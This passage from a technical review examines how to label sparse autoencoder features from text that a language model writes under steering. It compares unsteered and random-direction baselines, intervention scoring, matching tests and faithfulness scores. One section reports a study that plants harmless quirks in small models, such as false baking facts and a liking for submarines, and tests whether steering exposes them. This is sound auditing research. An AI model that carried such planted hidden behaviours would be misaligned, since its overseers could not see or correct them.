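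Agreement fell in smaller models and in later layers, where a feature's effect on the output is usually easiest to read from tokens. With 12,000 training labels, agreement was 4% to 7% at layer 22 of the 1B model.

Two demonstrations by Meng and colleagues are relevant to steering. When they added together the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the explainer produced the label "love of coffee". When they reversed a direction, the label changed from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan" in one case and from "recent events" to "dates and years" in another, so the new labels were related to the old ones rather than opposite. However, the explainer never saw a reversed direction in training, and Meng and colleagues selected the examples, so the labels for reversed directions are guesses about the effect of a negative push, which only steered text could confirm.

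Using any of these explainers as a substitute for steered-text labels would be a mistake. Their only input is the decoder direction, the part of the feature that acts on the output, but they were trained on labels that describe the text that activates a feature. Because this training rewarded agreement with activation-based labels, such agreement is no evidence about what the feature makes the model write.

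The method doesn't require that training target, though. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict how a model's output changes when some of its activations are replaced, so a model can learn to describe interventions. Steered-text labels could serve as targets too. Meng and colleagues' explainer reached 36% to 74% agreement after only 1,500 training labels. At Danilov and colleagues' rate of 72 texts per feature, that many labels would require 108,000 steered texts, about 2% of the number needed to steer every feature in a 65,536-feature SAE. None of these three papers tests whether an explainer would learn as quickly from steered-text labels, which are noisier.

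## Comparison with unsteered text and random directions

Steered text never depends on the feature alone, so an explainer that reads only steered text can mistake other influences for the feature's theme. The prompt sets a subject and a format, and the model has its own habits, such as the offers of help that chat models put at the end of their replies. Adding a long enough vector to the residual stream also disturbs what the model writes, whatever the vector's direction.

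To rule out a cause, the experimenter needs text that has the cause but lacks the feature:

| Comparison text | What it shares with the steered text | A label it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered text from the same prompts | The prompts and the model's habits | "Fantasy libraries", when a prompt asks for an elven archivist |
| Text steered by random directions of equal size | The prompts, the habits and the disturbance from a large push | "Melancholic", when random pushes also darken the mood |
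| Text steered by other features | All of these, plus whatever SAE features tend to do | "More vivid prose", when dozens of features have that effect |

The last comparison is necessary because features share some effects that random directions don't reproduce. Of the 529 features that Danilov and colleagues kept, 92 made the prose more vivid, compared with only about one of the 86 random directions that passed the same rule. A label such as "more vivid prose" would therefore distinguish a feature from random directions but not from the 91 other features with the same effect.

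Danilov and colleagues measured how far steering moves the model from its assistant persona towards a role, as a shift along one direction in the residual stream. Steering with a feature that points partly along that direction produces some shift automatically. As a baseline, they therefore steered with 40 randomly chosen SAE features and fitted a line that predicts the shift from a feature's overlap with the direction. For each target feature, they counted only the shift above this prediction.

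They applied this to the 11 "vivid prose" features that bring out the assistant when pushed the other way. The p-values were below $10^{-6}$ at most later layers, but they only measure whether the shift recurs across the 40 prompts, so they can be tiny for an effect that many features share. At the layer where each feature did best, its excess was between 1.0 and 3.7 times the spread of the random features. If the spread is roughly normal, about one random feature in six would match or beat a feature at the low end of that range.

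### Describing how two sets of texts differ

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines the general task of finding a description that is true more often of texts in one collection, $D_1$, than of texts in another, $D_0$. One suggested use was to explain a neuron, with the inputs that activate it as $D_1$ and other inputs as $D_0$. Labelling a feature by comparing steered text with a baseline is another case of this task, with the steered text as $D_1$ and the baseline as $D_0$. The task is not well defined without $D_0$, because "more often" is a comparison between the two collections.

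*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) extends the approach and requires each description to name a property that a single text either has or lacks. "Includes slang" qualifies, but "is more likely to include slang" doesn't, because nobody can check it on one text. Applying the same requirement to labels for steered text would let a judge count the texts that fit each label.

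The researchers selected the samples so that no single word was much more common in one set than in the other, to keep GPT-3 from proposing trivial differences such as "uses the word 'hey' more often". This choice, too, seems wrong for steered text. It would remove texts stuck in a loop, but also the best evidence for any feature whose main effect is to promote a few words, like the "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues describe.

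More recent work focuses on checking the proposed difference. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model typically reads about 20 pairs of answers, each with one answer from before an intervention and one from after, and states how they differ. The statement must then pass a blinded test on held-out texts. The test uses different prompts from the first step, because answers to the same prompt are so similar that they would make the test too easy.

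*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) contains a convenient pair of measures for such a test. Take $n$ prompts with one answer from each of two models. For each pair, the judge's verdict $J$ is 1 if the description applies and points to the right model, −1 if it applies but points to the wrong one, and 0 if neither answer shows it. Then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs with } J \neq 0}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with } J = 1}{\text{pairs with } J \neq 0}$$

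Frequency and accuracy both carry over to comparing a single model's text with and without steering. In an invented example with 60 held-out pairs for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' games feature, "mentions games" applies to 45 pairs and identifies the steered text in 42 of them, giving a frequency of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.93. "Introduces a group of people", which comes from the opening "We", applies to 20 pairs and identifies the steered text in 11. Its accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than chance, so the theme probably comes from the prompt.

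An explainer that sees both steered and unsteered text can still mislabel a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken's judge was shown the unsteered answer but credited a feature with making Llama talk about its own functioning. Counting how often the labelled behaviour appears in held-out pairs of steered and unsteered text would have been a better safeguard than relying on the explainer to notice the difference.

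### Random directions that pass the test

High accuracy shows that steering changed the text in the way described, but not that this particular direction was responsible, since a vector of the same size in another direction might have had the same effect. Danilov and colleagues ran random vectors through their entire steering procedure to find out how often this happens.

Danilov and colleagues drew 50 directions at each of their three layers from an isotropic Gaussian, which favours no direction over any other. They scaled each one by the peak activation of a randomly chosen real feature. They then put the scaled vectors through the same prompts, steerinterp and the 10-of-12 rule, and classified by hand the directions that passed.

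| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed | 36 of 50 (72%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Of these, indistinct | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Of the real features that passed, indistinct | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Random directions with a distinct effect, out of all 50 | 11 (22%) | 7 (14%) | 3 (6%) |

The last row follows from the first two. "Indistinct" again means without a clear, consistent effect.

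Passing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a real feature. Random directions pass 72% of the time at layer 9, and a real feature can pass at most 100% of the time, so a pass there raises the odds by a factor of at most $1/0.72$, or about 1.4. At layer 22 the factor is at most 2.5. The rule does protect against coincidence, but steering in a random direction changes all twelve texts, and steerinterp is then asked to find a single coherent change.

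Steering along random directions can produce themes as well as vague disturbances. Based on the percentages from Danilov and colleagues, about 65 of the 86 random directions that passed had indistinct effects, 11 changed the structure of the text, and 10 had a nameable tone, concept or narrative effect. Those 10 are about 7% of the 150 random directions tested. If all 65,536 directions in one of their SAEs did no better than random, steering them would still produce roughly 4,400 labels of this kind.

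The tone labels for random directions included "atmospheric", "grounded", "melancholic" and "soft", and the concept labels were "burdens" and "simplification". Danilov and colleagues also gave the labels "atmospheric", "grounded", "melancholic" and "simplification" to real features. These labels may be correct for the real features, but the steered text alone is no better evidence for them than the text that led to the same labels for random directions. The feature labels "dog", "teacher" and "heavy machinery" are more credible because no random direction received a similar label.

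Effects that summon the assistant or bring out its traits never appeared among the random directions, and Danilov and colleagues conclude that a large enough push alone doesn't explain them. The evidence is mostly from layer 9, where 8 of 108 real features had such effects. If random directions had them equally often, the chance of seeing none in 36 would be about 6%. At the two later layers, only 7 of 421 real features had them, and at the same rate, 50 random directions would include none about 40% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the "vivid prose" features, which made up a quarter of the real features at layer 9 and none of the random directions.

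Danilov and colleagues argue that the control doesn't weaken their main claims, because those are about which effects appear across whole populations of features, at which layer and in what proportion. This is a fair defence of their paper, but it doesn't apply to labelling an SAE's features one by one, since each label is a separate claim about one direction.

The control has two limits. The real features had passed several filters based on when they activate, and the random directions had not, so some of the gap in distinctness may come from the filters. The paper also reports how many real features survived every step but not how many entered the steering stage, so the 72% for random directions cannot be compared with a pass rate for real features. Steering a random sample of unfiltered SAE features would address both problems.

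Steering vectors of equal size may not cause equal disturbance. Random directions can also damage the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random vectors matched in geometry to their feature steering vectors reduced lexical diversity by a third.

### Open questions and narrow measures

Random directions seem to have far less effect when the experimenter measures one behaviour chosen in advance. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and counted how often it gave in to a cue in the prompt. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned version and the base model. The unsteered base model gave in 18% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to 87% at layer 12 and 88% at layer 14, while adding a random direction of the same expected length gave 18% and 17%.

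Adding a random vector may well have changed the wording of those answers, but counting how often the model caved wouldn't detect that. An explainer that can name any theme could detect it, and it has thousands of possible themes to choose from. This is probably the main reason a random vector doesn't change the caving count but passes an open-ended test 72% of the time.

Random noise can affect narrow measures too, though. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies a vector for backtracking, in which a model breaks off with "Wait" and reconsiders. The vector raised the share of "Wait" more than any of the five controls, which included the mean activation, random Gaussian noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. But the noise also had a noticeable effect on "Wait", and the researchers observed that the text remained coherent while the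 model backtracked more. They don't explain this, but noise may trigger something the model already tends to do.

Some of the model's habits may appear only when it is disturbed, and in that case unsteered text doesn't show all of them. An explainer comparing the noisy texts with unsteered ones would then find a real, recurring difference, and could reasonably label the noise "second thoughts".

### A planted behaviour with a known answer

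Nobody knows the correct label of an SAE feature, so these controls can only cast doubt on a label. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure similar to steered-text labelling in a setting where the answer is known. They made model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour, by training small language models to have a harmless quirk. They then amplified the change that training had made inside each model and had a second language model guess the quirk from the resulting text.

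Their steering vector is a difference between two models' activations, not an SAE feature. They ran the trained model and a reference model, a checkpoint from before the quirk training, on 10,000 ordinary chat prompts and answers, and took the difference near the start of the answer. They adapted the method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, whose main claim is that such differences reveal the subject of the training even on unrelated text.

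There were three quirks. The table gives the rates for the models built on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model:

| Quirk | Rate on relevant prompts before training | After training | Rate on unrelated prompts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes, such as using frozen butter | 3.2% | 23–31% | 0–0.3% |
| A preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9–15% | 0–0.5% |
| Mentions of submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 75–81% | 0–0.4% |

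Szablewski and colleagues planted each quirk by seven methods. Six fine-tuned the model after its normal training, using chat transcripts, documents that imply the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated, altered less than 2.5% of the preference data in the model's original training. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. They tuned the training so that models given the same quirk by different methods showed it about equally often, since a quirk that appears more often is easier to spot.

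For each model, the test ran as follows:

1. **Choose a strength.** A grader found the largest coefficient at which the text stayed coherent.
2. **Generate.** The model answered 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It wrote six steered and six unsteered answers to each, up to 512 tokens long.
3. **Guess.** An investigator, a language model that didn't know the quirk, read all 240 texts and proposed one.
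4. **Score.** A grader that did know the quirk rated the guess from 1 to 5 for how well it matched.

They repeated this 16 times, with five investigators per round and three graders per guess, so every model received 240 scores at each layer.

### How the training affected the scores

The scores depended heavily on how the quirk was introduced into the model, even among versions that showed it equally often. Integrated models were usually among the hardest to read. In an earlier version of the paper, Szablewski and colleagues reported ratios of 1.2 to 20.4 between the scores of the most and least readable versions of a quirk. This range covers steering and two other methods and excludes scores no better than noise.

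Steering revealed the submarine quirk less well when it was planted with synthetic data instead of adapted existing data. This held for every training method that was repeated with synthetic data. For the cake quirk, changing only the order of the training data made little difference. Most of the models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers revealed it much less clearly under steering than the original models did.

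No ranking of the methods held across all models and quirks. With steering, the methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma-3-1b-it on the Italian food quirk, but their rankings differed substantially between the two models on the submarine quirk. The best layer was in the middle of the network for Italian food and at the end for submarines.

Some of this could come from the steering strengths, because the coefficients chosen with the coherence grader often differed between versions of a quirk. In an informal check, using the family's smallest coefficient for every version lowered the high scores, but using the largest didn't raise the low ones.

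These models had a known behaviour that appeared in 9% to 81% of relevant answers, yet the investigator often couldn't guess it from the text produced by amplifying the corresponding change. An SAE feature whose steered text has no visible theme may likewise have a function that this method misses.

### Removing the unsteered text

Szablewski and colleagues also varied what the investigator read. The full set of variations ran on the OLMo models at layer 14 of 16:

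| Steered texts | Unsteered texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | The main condition |
| 60 | 60 | Very similar |
| 120 | 0 | Very similar |
| 0 | 120 | Close to the lowest score for most models |

The second row is there to make the comparison fair, because the last two conditions contain only half as much text as the first.

The investigator did about as well with steered text alone as with steered and unsteered text together. This is surprising, because the 20 prompts have themes that an investigator without a baseline could mistake for effects of steering. Four ask for quiet indoor activities or hobbies, and two involve a power cut. Judging by the scores, the investigator seldom made this mistake. A planted subject such as submarines stands out in a bedtime story about a robot, and a capable language model presumably knows what ordinary answers to such prompts look like.

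The last row is a control. If the investigator could guess the quirk from unsteered text, a correct guess from steered text wouldn't show that steering had revealed anything. For the seven OLMo cake models, unsteered text alone scored between 1.01 and 1.11, so this wasn't a concern.

Leakage into unsteered text was a concern for two of the submarine models, those trained on documents. Szablewski and colleagues excluded them from the main results because their unsteered scores were high. These models had mentioned submarines in a military context in only 1.0% and 2.0% of answers to unrelated prompts, but that would be one or two of 120 texts, which an investigator looking for oddities might well notice. Leakage can't fully explain the high scores, because the Gemma versions leaked at similar rates and still had low scores.

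### Which comparison a label needs most

The results of Szablewski and colleagues' ablation and Danilov and colleagues' control are compatible because they concern different baselines and different kinds of theme. Taken at face value, the ablation suggests that the baseline hardly matters, while the control suggests that a label without one is nearly worthless.

The planted-behaviour study doesn't include random directions, and it has little need for them because its grader knows the correct answer. A random direction that makes every story gloomier won't lead an investigator to guess "submarines". An unlabelled feature has no known answer to check against, so a guess of "gloomy" would be recorded as its label. Of the three baselines, only random directions show how often the whole procedure, including the explainer, finds a theme where no feature exists.

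The ablation also covers only themes that are subjects, not tone or format. Many of Danilov and colleagues' labels, such as "casual", "humble" or "concise", are relative to how the model normally writes, so an explainer that hasn't seen its normal writing has to guess. Neither study tests this case. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the unsteered text when looking for tone and format, and to leave it out when looking for subjects, which would cut the explainer's reading by a third in Danilov and colleagues' setup. The type of vector also matters, because a difference between two models concentrates what one round of training changed, while a single SAE feature may have a fainter effect that is harder to recognise without a comparison.

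The random control adds little computation. Fifty random directions with 72 texts each require 3,600 texts per layer, less than 0.1% of the number needed to steer every feature in a 65,536-feature SAE, and the same set can be used for every feature at that layer. The experimenter can publish the share of random directions that received a label alongside the feature labels, and mark any feature whose label was also given to a random direction.

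A label based on steered text may be correct even if it wasn't compared with unsteered text or random directions, but readers can't tell how easily the same procedure would have produced a label from those. This doubt is greatest for labels that name a mood or a general quality of the prose, and smaller for labels that name a concrete subject recurring in answers to unrelated prompts.

Once the experimenter has steered with every feature in the SAE, text steered by other features is available for comparison without any extra generation. A judge can then check whether a finished label fits its own feature's texts better than it fits other features' texts, which is a stricter test than any comparison made while writing the label.

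## Testing whether a label fits the steered text

Two groups have built tests that use steered text to check whether a label is any good. Paulo and colleagues measure how much more probable a label becomes once a language model has read text from the amplified feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a judge use the label to pick which of three sets of texts came from the feature. Both tests work on any label, whether the explainer wrote it from steered text, token lists or activating passages, so experimenters can also use them to compare those labelling methods.

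### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues define the intervention score of a label as

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\ln p_M(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\ln p_M(z \mid g)]\,\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the label and $x$ is a prompt drawn from a distribution $\pi$. The text $i$ is what the model writes from $x$ with the feature amplified, and $g$ is what it writes from $x$ with no intervention, which Paulo and colleagues call the clean text. $M$ is a second language model, the scorer, and $p_M(z \mid i)$ is the probability it gives to the words of the label after reading $i$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

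The scorer is the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which Paulo and colleagues chose over a chat model because its probabilities are better calibrated. Its prompt contains worked examples, each a passage followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, such as "Asia" or "fruits and vegetables". The text under test comes last, followed by the same sentence ending with the label being tested.

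Suppose the label is "numbers" and the experimenter has three prompts. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation is:

| Prompt | Log-probability after steered text | Log-probability after clean text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 | −5.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −4.2 | −4.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 2.2 |

The score is the average difference, 1.5. Since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, the steered text makes the label about 4.5 times as probable as the clean text does. A label like "English sentences", which suits both texts equally well, would score about zero. A long or unusual label has a low probability in both columns, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

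The score also rises with the strength of the push, however good or bad the label is. Suppose that at a much higher strength the model writes only digits, and the log-probability of "numbers" becomes −1.5 for every prompt. The score for the same feature and label then rises from 1.5 to 3.4. A random direction could score as well if the push were strong enough to make the model repeat one word and the explainer gave that word as the label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions with the same average KL divergence from the clean predictions.

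The 30 scoring prompts for each feature are activating passages cut at the first active token, like the ten passages the explainer reads. Paulo and colleagues draw the same number of these 40 passages from each fifth of the feature's activation range. The model continues each scoring prompt with up to 8 tokens, once steered and once clean. Because these prompts already lead toward the feature's theme, the clean text may contain it too, which would lower the score.

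Paulo and colleagues ran the main comparison on an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For one control, they shuffled the labels among the features. For the other, they ran the whole procedure, including the explainer, on a randomly initialised SAE of the same size. The real features with their own labels scored higher than both controls, and the gap between real and random features widened as the interventions got stronger. Random features scored low even in late layers, where the real ones did best.

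That seems to conflict with the control that Danilov and colleagues ran, in which 40% to 72% of random directions passed. The most important of several differences between the procedures is probably that Paulo and colleagues score a label on texts the explainer hasn't read. A theme that the explainer found by chance in ten prompts is unlikely to recur in the next 30. Danilov and colleagues may also have pushed much harder, because they didn't match the KL divergence.

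Intervention scoring suits only a narrow range of labels. Its phrase "contains an amplified amount of" works well with "numbers" but badly with "tells the story in the first person".

### The three-way matching test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the feature with other features instead of with clean text. For each label, the test runs as follows:

1. **Generate.** The model continues three openings at four strengths with the feature amplified or suppressed, which gives 12 texts.
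2. **Add competitors.** It does the same for two other features chosen at random, at strengths that produce the same KL divergences.
3. **Choose.** GPT-4o mini, the judge, reads the label and the three sets, gives a short reason, and then names the set that fits the label best. It has to choose one.

The label passes if the judge names the feature's own set. A judge that guessed would be right a third of the time.

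The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. The MaxAct labels come from activating passages, and the VocabProj and TokenChange labels come from lists of promoted and suppressed tokens. For the last two columns, Gur-Arieh and colleagues either gave the explainer all three kinds of evidence at once or joined the three finished labels into one. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.9 to ±2.9 points.

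| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence, one label | Three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAE | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
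| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

(An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and an MLP SAE is one trained on its output.)

Token-based labels beat activation-based ones on this test in Gemma and in the Llama neurons. In Llama's residual stream, however, the VocabProj labels did 7.6 points worse than the activation-based ones, and in GPT-2's residual stream all three kinds of label are within error of each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that token-based labels do better across all models. Combining labels gives a more consistent gain, though it is also small outside Gemma.

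These scores include lucky guesses. Suppose the judge recognises the right set for a fraction $k$ of features and guesses for the rest. Then the score is $s = k + (1-k)/3$, so $k = (3s-1)/2$. The best score for Gemma's residual stream, 66.9%, corresponds to recognising about half of the features, and a quarter of the passes were luck. For activation-based labels on Gemma's MLP SAE, 35.1% corresponds to recognising fewer than 3%, and more than nine in ten of the passes were luck.

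The scores for MLP features are low whichever label is used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these features are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. The strengths were matched by KL divergence, so steering changed the predictions about as much for MLP features as for the others, but the changes were harder to recognise.

They also checked the judge, GPT-4o mini, against people. Three graduate students did the same three-way task for 100 features with VocabProj labels, half from Gemma and half from Llama. The researchers then used a statistical test to compare how well the judge and each student agreed with the other two students. With a margin of 0.15 in its favour, the judge did at least as well as each of the three students (p = 0.03). So GPT-4o mini can stand in for a graduate student on this task, but this result doesn't show whether the task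 itself is well designed.

In a separate check, six graduate students directly rated labels for 100 Gemma SAE features. The combined labels again did best, but VocabProj did slightly worse on the output side than expected from the matching test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty in noticing subtle changes spread over many texts.

### Better explainers reading the same passages

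He and colleagues reran the matching test in 2026 on 300 unseen features at each of two layers in three models, using labels from stronger explainers. GPT-4o mini wrote Neuronpedia's default activation-based labels. Replacing them with GPT-5's raised the score by 5 to 21 points on a test of inputs, in which a model writes sentences from the label and the experimenter checks whether they activate the feature. On the steered text, the same change moved the score by −2 to +7 points.

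So a much better reader of activating passages is much better at describing what activates a feature, but only a little better at describing what the feature does. One would expect this if much of the missing information isn't in the passages.

Two other results from the same paper support this. In Gemma-2-9B, the input score of the paper's own trained explainer stayed above 80% in the last third of the network, while its matching score kept falling, reaching its lowest value at 90% of the depth. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, every kind of label scored between 33% and 40%, barely above guessing. Either those features have no effect that a judge can recognise in short texts, or none of the explainers described that effect.

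### Keeping the texts apart

Either test unfairly favours a label if the scorer or judge reads the same steered texts that the explainer used to write it. For example, the 12 texts from a feature with no effect might mention bowling twice by chance, and an explainer asked for a theme may answer "bowling". The judge then finds bowling in one of the three sets and picks it. Such a label passes nearly every time, whereas on fresh texts it would pass about a third of the time.

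Fresh samples from the same prompts remove these accidents, but not themes that the feature produces only with a particular prompt, so it is better to hold out whole prompts. Themes that come from the prompt alone matter less here, because the competitors (or the clean text) start from the same prompts and contain the same themes.

The papers handle this differently:

- Paulo and colleagues score on held-out prompts, but these come from the same population of activating passages as the explainer's, so a high score doesn't tell anyone whether the label holds on a neutral prompt.
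- Gur-Arieh and colleagues have no overlap to worry about, because none of their explainers reads continuations of the three test openings.
- He and colleagues hold out features, since their explainer is a trained model that could otherwise have memorised the labels.
- Danilov and colleagues hold nothing out, so their rule of ten texts out of twelve filters labels and can't double as a test of them.

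### Vague labels

A label can also pass the matching test by being true of many features, as long as it isn't true of the two competitors. Suppose a label fits a share $q$ of all features, including the one it was written for, and the judge picks at random among the sets that it fits. With $n$ sets in total, the judge names the right one with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{n\,q}$$

The label "more vivid prose" fitted 92 of the 529 features that Danilov and colleagues kept, so $q \approx 0.17$. With three sets, the judge would be right 84% of the time. That is higher than any score in the table above, even though the label hardly distinguishes one feature from another. With ten sets the label's score falls to 49%, while a label that fits one feature in ten thousand would still score close to 100%. Adding sets takes little extra work if the experimenter has already steered with other features,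 at least until the judge's prompt gets too long to read carefully.

The joined labels in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' table may benefit from a similar effect. A label made of three descriptions can pass if any one of them is right, because the test doesn't penalise wrong descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that short descriptions are easier to match to texts than long, detailed ones. I don't think the published scores are enough to separate the two explanations. One could check by joining a feature's label to two labels from unrelated features and measuring how much the score drops.

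Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell the VocabProj explainer to avoid generic answers, but do little else about vague labels. Paulo and colleagues' score doesn't penalise vagueness either, because it compares steered text only with clean text, and a label like "more vivid prose" gets full marks in that comparison. However, they also score shuffled labels, which checks the batch as a whole. If most labels were this vague, labels from other features would score nearly as well as the right ones.

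He and colleagues measured vagueness without steered text. They took 2,000 features from one Llama layer and selected the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions. They then calculated the share of these pairs whose labels were among the most similar 10% of all pairs. If the labels were unrelated to the directions, this share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default Neuronpedia labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for their own explainer's. The measure is imperfect because the least similar pairs include opposite directions, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" deserve related labels.

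### Measuring how often the theme appears

In a forced choice, a theme that turns up in two of the 12 texts may be enough for a pass. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure the rate directly with a score they call faithfulness. The model continues random passages from a corpus while the experimenters set the feature to several multiples of its peak activation, and a judge decides for each continuation whether it expresses the labelled concept. If $R_0$ is the share that does so with the feature set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

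$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

With invented shares of 2% at zero and 10%, 31% and 24% at three strengths, the score is $(0.31 - 0.02)/0.98 \approx 0.30$.

On 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, labels built from the tokens a feature promotes averaged 0.29, and labels built from activating passages averaged 0.21. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' result for the same model. Even at the best strength, though, only about a fifth to a third of the continuations expressed the concept. In another of Puri and colleagues' comparisons, the score stayed at 0.17 when the explainer saw 50 activating passages instead of 5, which fits the small gains from stronger explainers.

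Taking the highest score across several steering strengths favours lucky samples. A vague label can also score well, because the score divides the gain from steering by the share of ordinary texts that don't fit the label. If 90% of ordinary texts fit and 95% of steered ones do, the score is 0.5. Puri and colleagues assume that concepts are rare in ordinary text, which holds for "the Golden Gate Bridge" but not for "descriptive language". They also acknowledge that they don't check whether the steered text is grammatical or meaningful, and that the score can't detect features that suppress their concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free prose, uses the same faithfulness test.

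*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, uses a design that would address several of these problems. For each of 20 prompts, a judge sees an unsteered text, a text steered with the feature, and a text steered with a random direction of equal norm, in shuffled order and without being told which is which. The judge rates each text separately from 0 to 4 for how strongly the target concept appears, and flags any text that is broken. A vague label would get similar ratings on all three texts, and a loop of repeated words would be flagged. For labels like "more vivid prose", it would be useful to add texts steered with other SAE features to the comparison.

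### Noise

For one feature, the matching test gives only a pass or a fail, and a useless label passes a third of the time. If the test is repeated five times with new competitors, a judge that guesses would be right every time for only 0.4% of features, though that is still about 270 features in an SAE with 65,536. Repeats that reuse the feature's own 12 texts aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

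Gur-Arieh et al. say their test is fairly noisy and rely on averages over thousands of features. With fewer features, even the averages are imprecise. He et al. resampled their 300 features from a Llama layer 10,000 times to see how much their comparison depended on the sample. Their explainer's labels beat GPT-5's by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 12.0, and the default Neuronpedia labels by 6.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 12.7.

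Intervention scoring is better suited to single features because it yields 30 differences instead of one verdict. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure), the standard error of a feature's score would be $1.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.27$. The experimenter could then set aside any feature whose score is within two standard errors of zero.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether reading whole steered texts produces better labels than reading token lists or activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Puri and colleagues compare token-based with activation-based labels. Paulo and colleagues write labels from next-token changes and score them differently from activation-based labels, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. Danilov and colleagues write labels from whole texts, but they check them against human readers, not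 against other labels for the same features. A non-exhaustive search found no study that makes the direct comparison.

Such a study wouldn't take much compute. With 300 features, the intervals in He and colleagues' study are about ±6 points, so 1,200 features should narrow them to about ±3. At 72 texts per feature for the explainer and 12 for the test, the study would need about 100,000 steered texts, roughly 2% of the number needed for a whole SAE of 65,536 features. Other features' test texts could serve as competitors, and Neuronpedia already has activation-based labels for many SAEs.

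The existing tests would need longer continuations, because 8 or 25 tokens are too few to show tone, format and stance, where whole texts should help most. The explainer and the judge would also need to read texts steered at the same strength. If the explainer read texts at twice the feature's peak activation and the judge read texts at a KL divergence of 0.25, a correct label could fail because its theme doesn't appear at the judge's lower strength.

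## Agreement with labels made from activating examples

Those tests score one label at a time. An experimenter can also label a feature twice, once from what it makes the model write and once from the passages that activate it. They then have to judge whether the two labels agree, and what to believe about the feature if they don't.

### What agreement can mean

In the narrowest sense, two labels agree when they use the same words. This is easy to check but often misleading, since "purchasing activities" and "buying and selling" share no content words though they describe nearly the same thing.

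A more useful test is whether two labels name the same concept, perhaps at different levels of generality, as "sparrows" and "birds" do. A person, a language model or an embedding model can judge this. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. All three make mistakes. Llama was wrong in about a third of the disagreements that Kharlapenko and colleagues reread.

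Labels can also agree in the sense of doing equally well on the same test, but equal averages don't show whether they pass for the same features. If labels from steered text and labels from passages each pass the matching test for 50 of 100 features, they may pass for the same 50 or for two entirely different sets of 50. A comparison of two labelling methods should therefore count how often both labels pass, how often only one does, and how often neither does. Even when both labels for a feature pass, they may describe different things, because a judge choosing among three sets of texts needs only a loose fit.

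### One hundred features compared by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels for 100 features from SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. For each feature, they read the activation-based label next to the VocabProj label, which the explainer wrote from a token list. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example: activation-based label | Example: token-list label |
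|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling | Genres of storytelling, especially drama, horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Token-list label more general | 23% | A more specific concept within the subject on the right | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

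In the complementary group, the two labels describe different but compatible parts of what the feature does. The feature in the table might promote words for time in reports about politics, much as the "war" feature promotes that word in reports about business.

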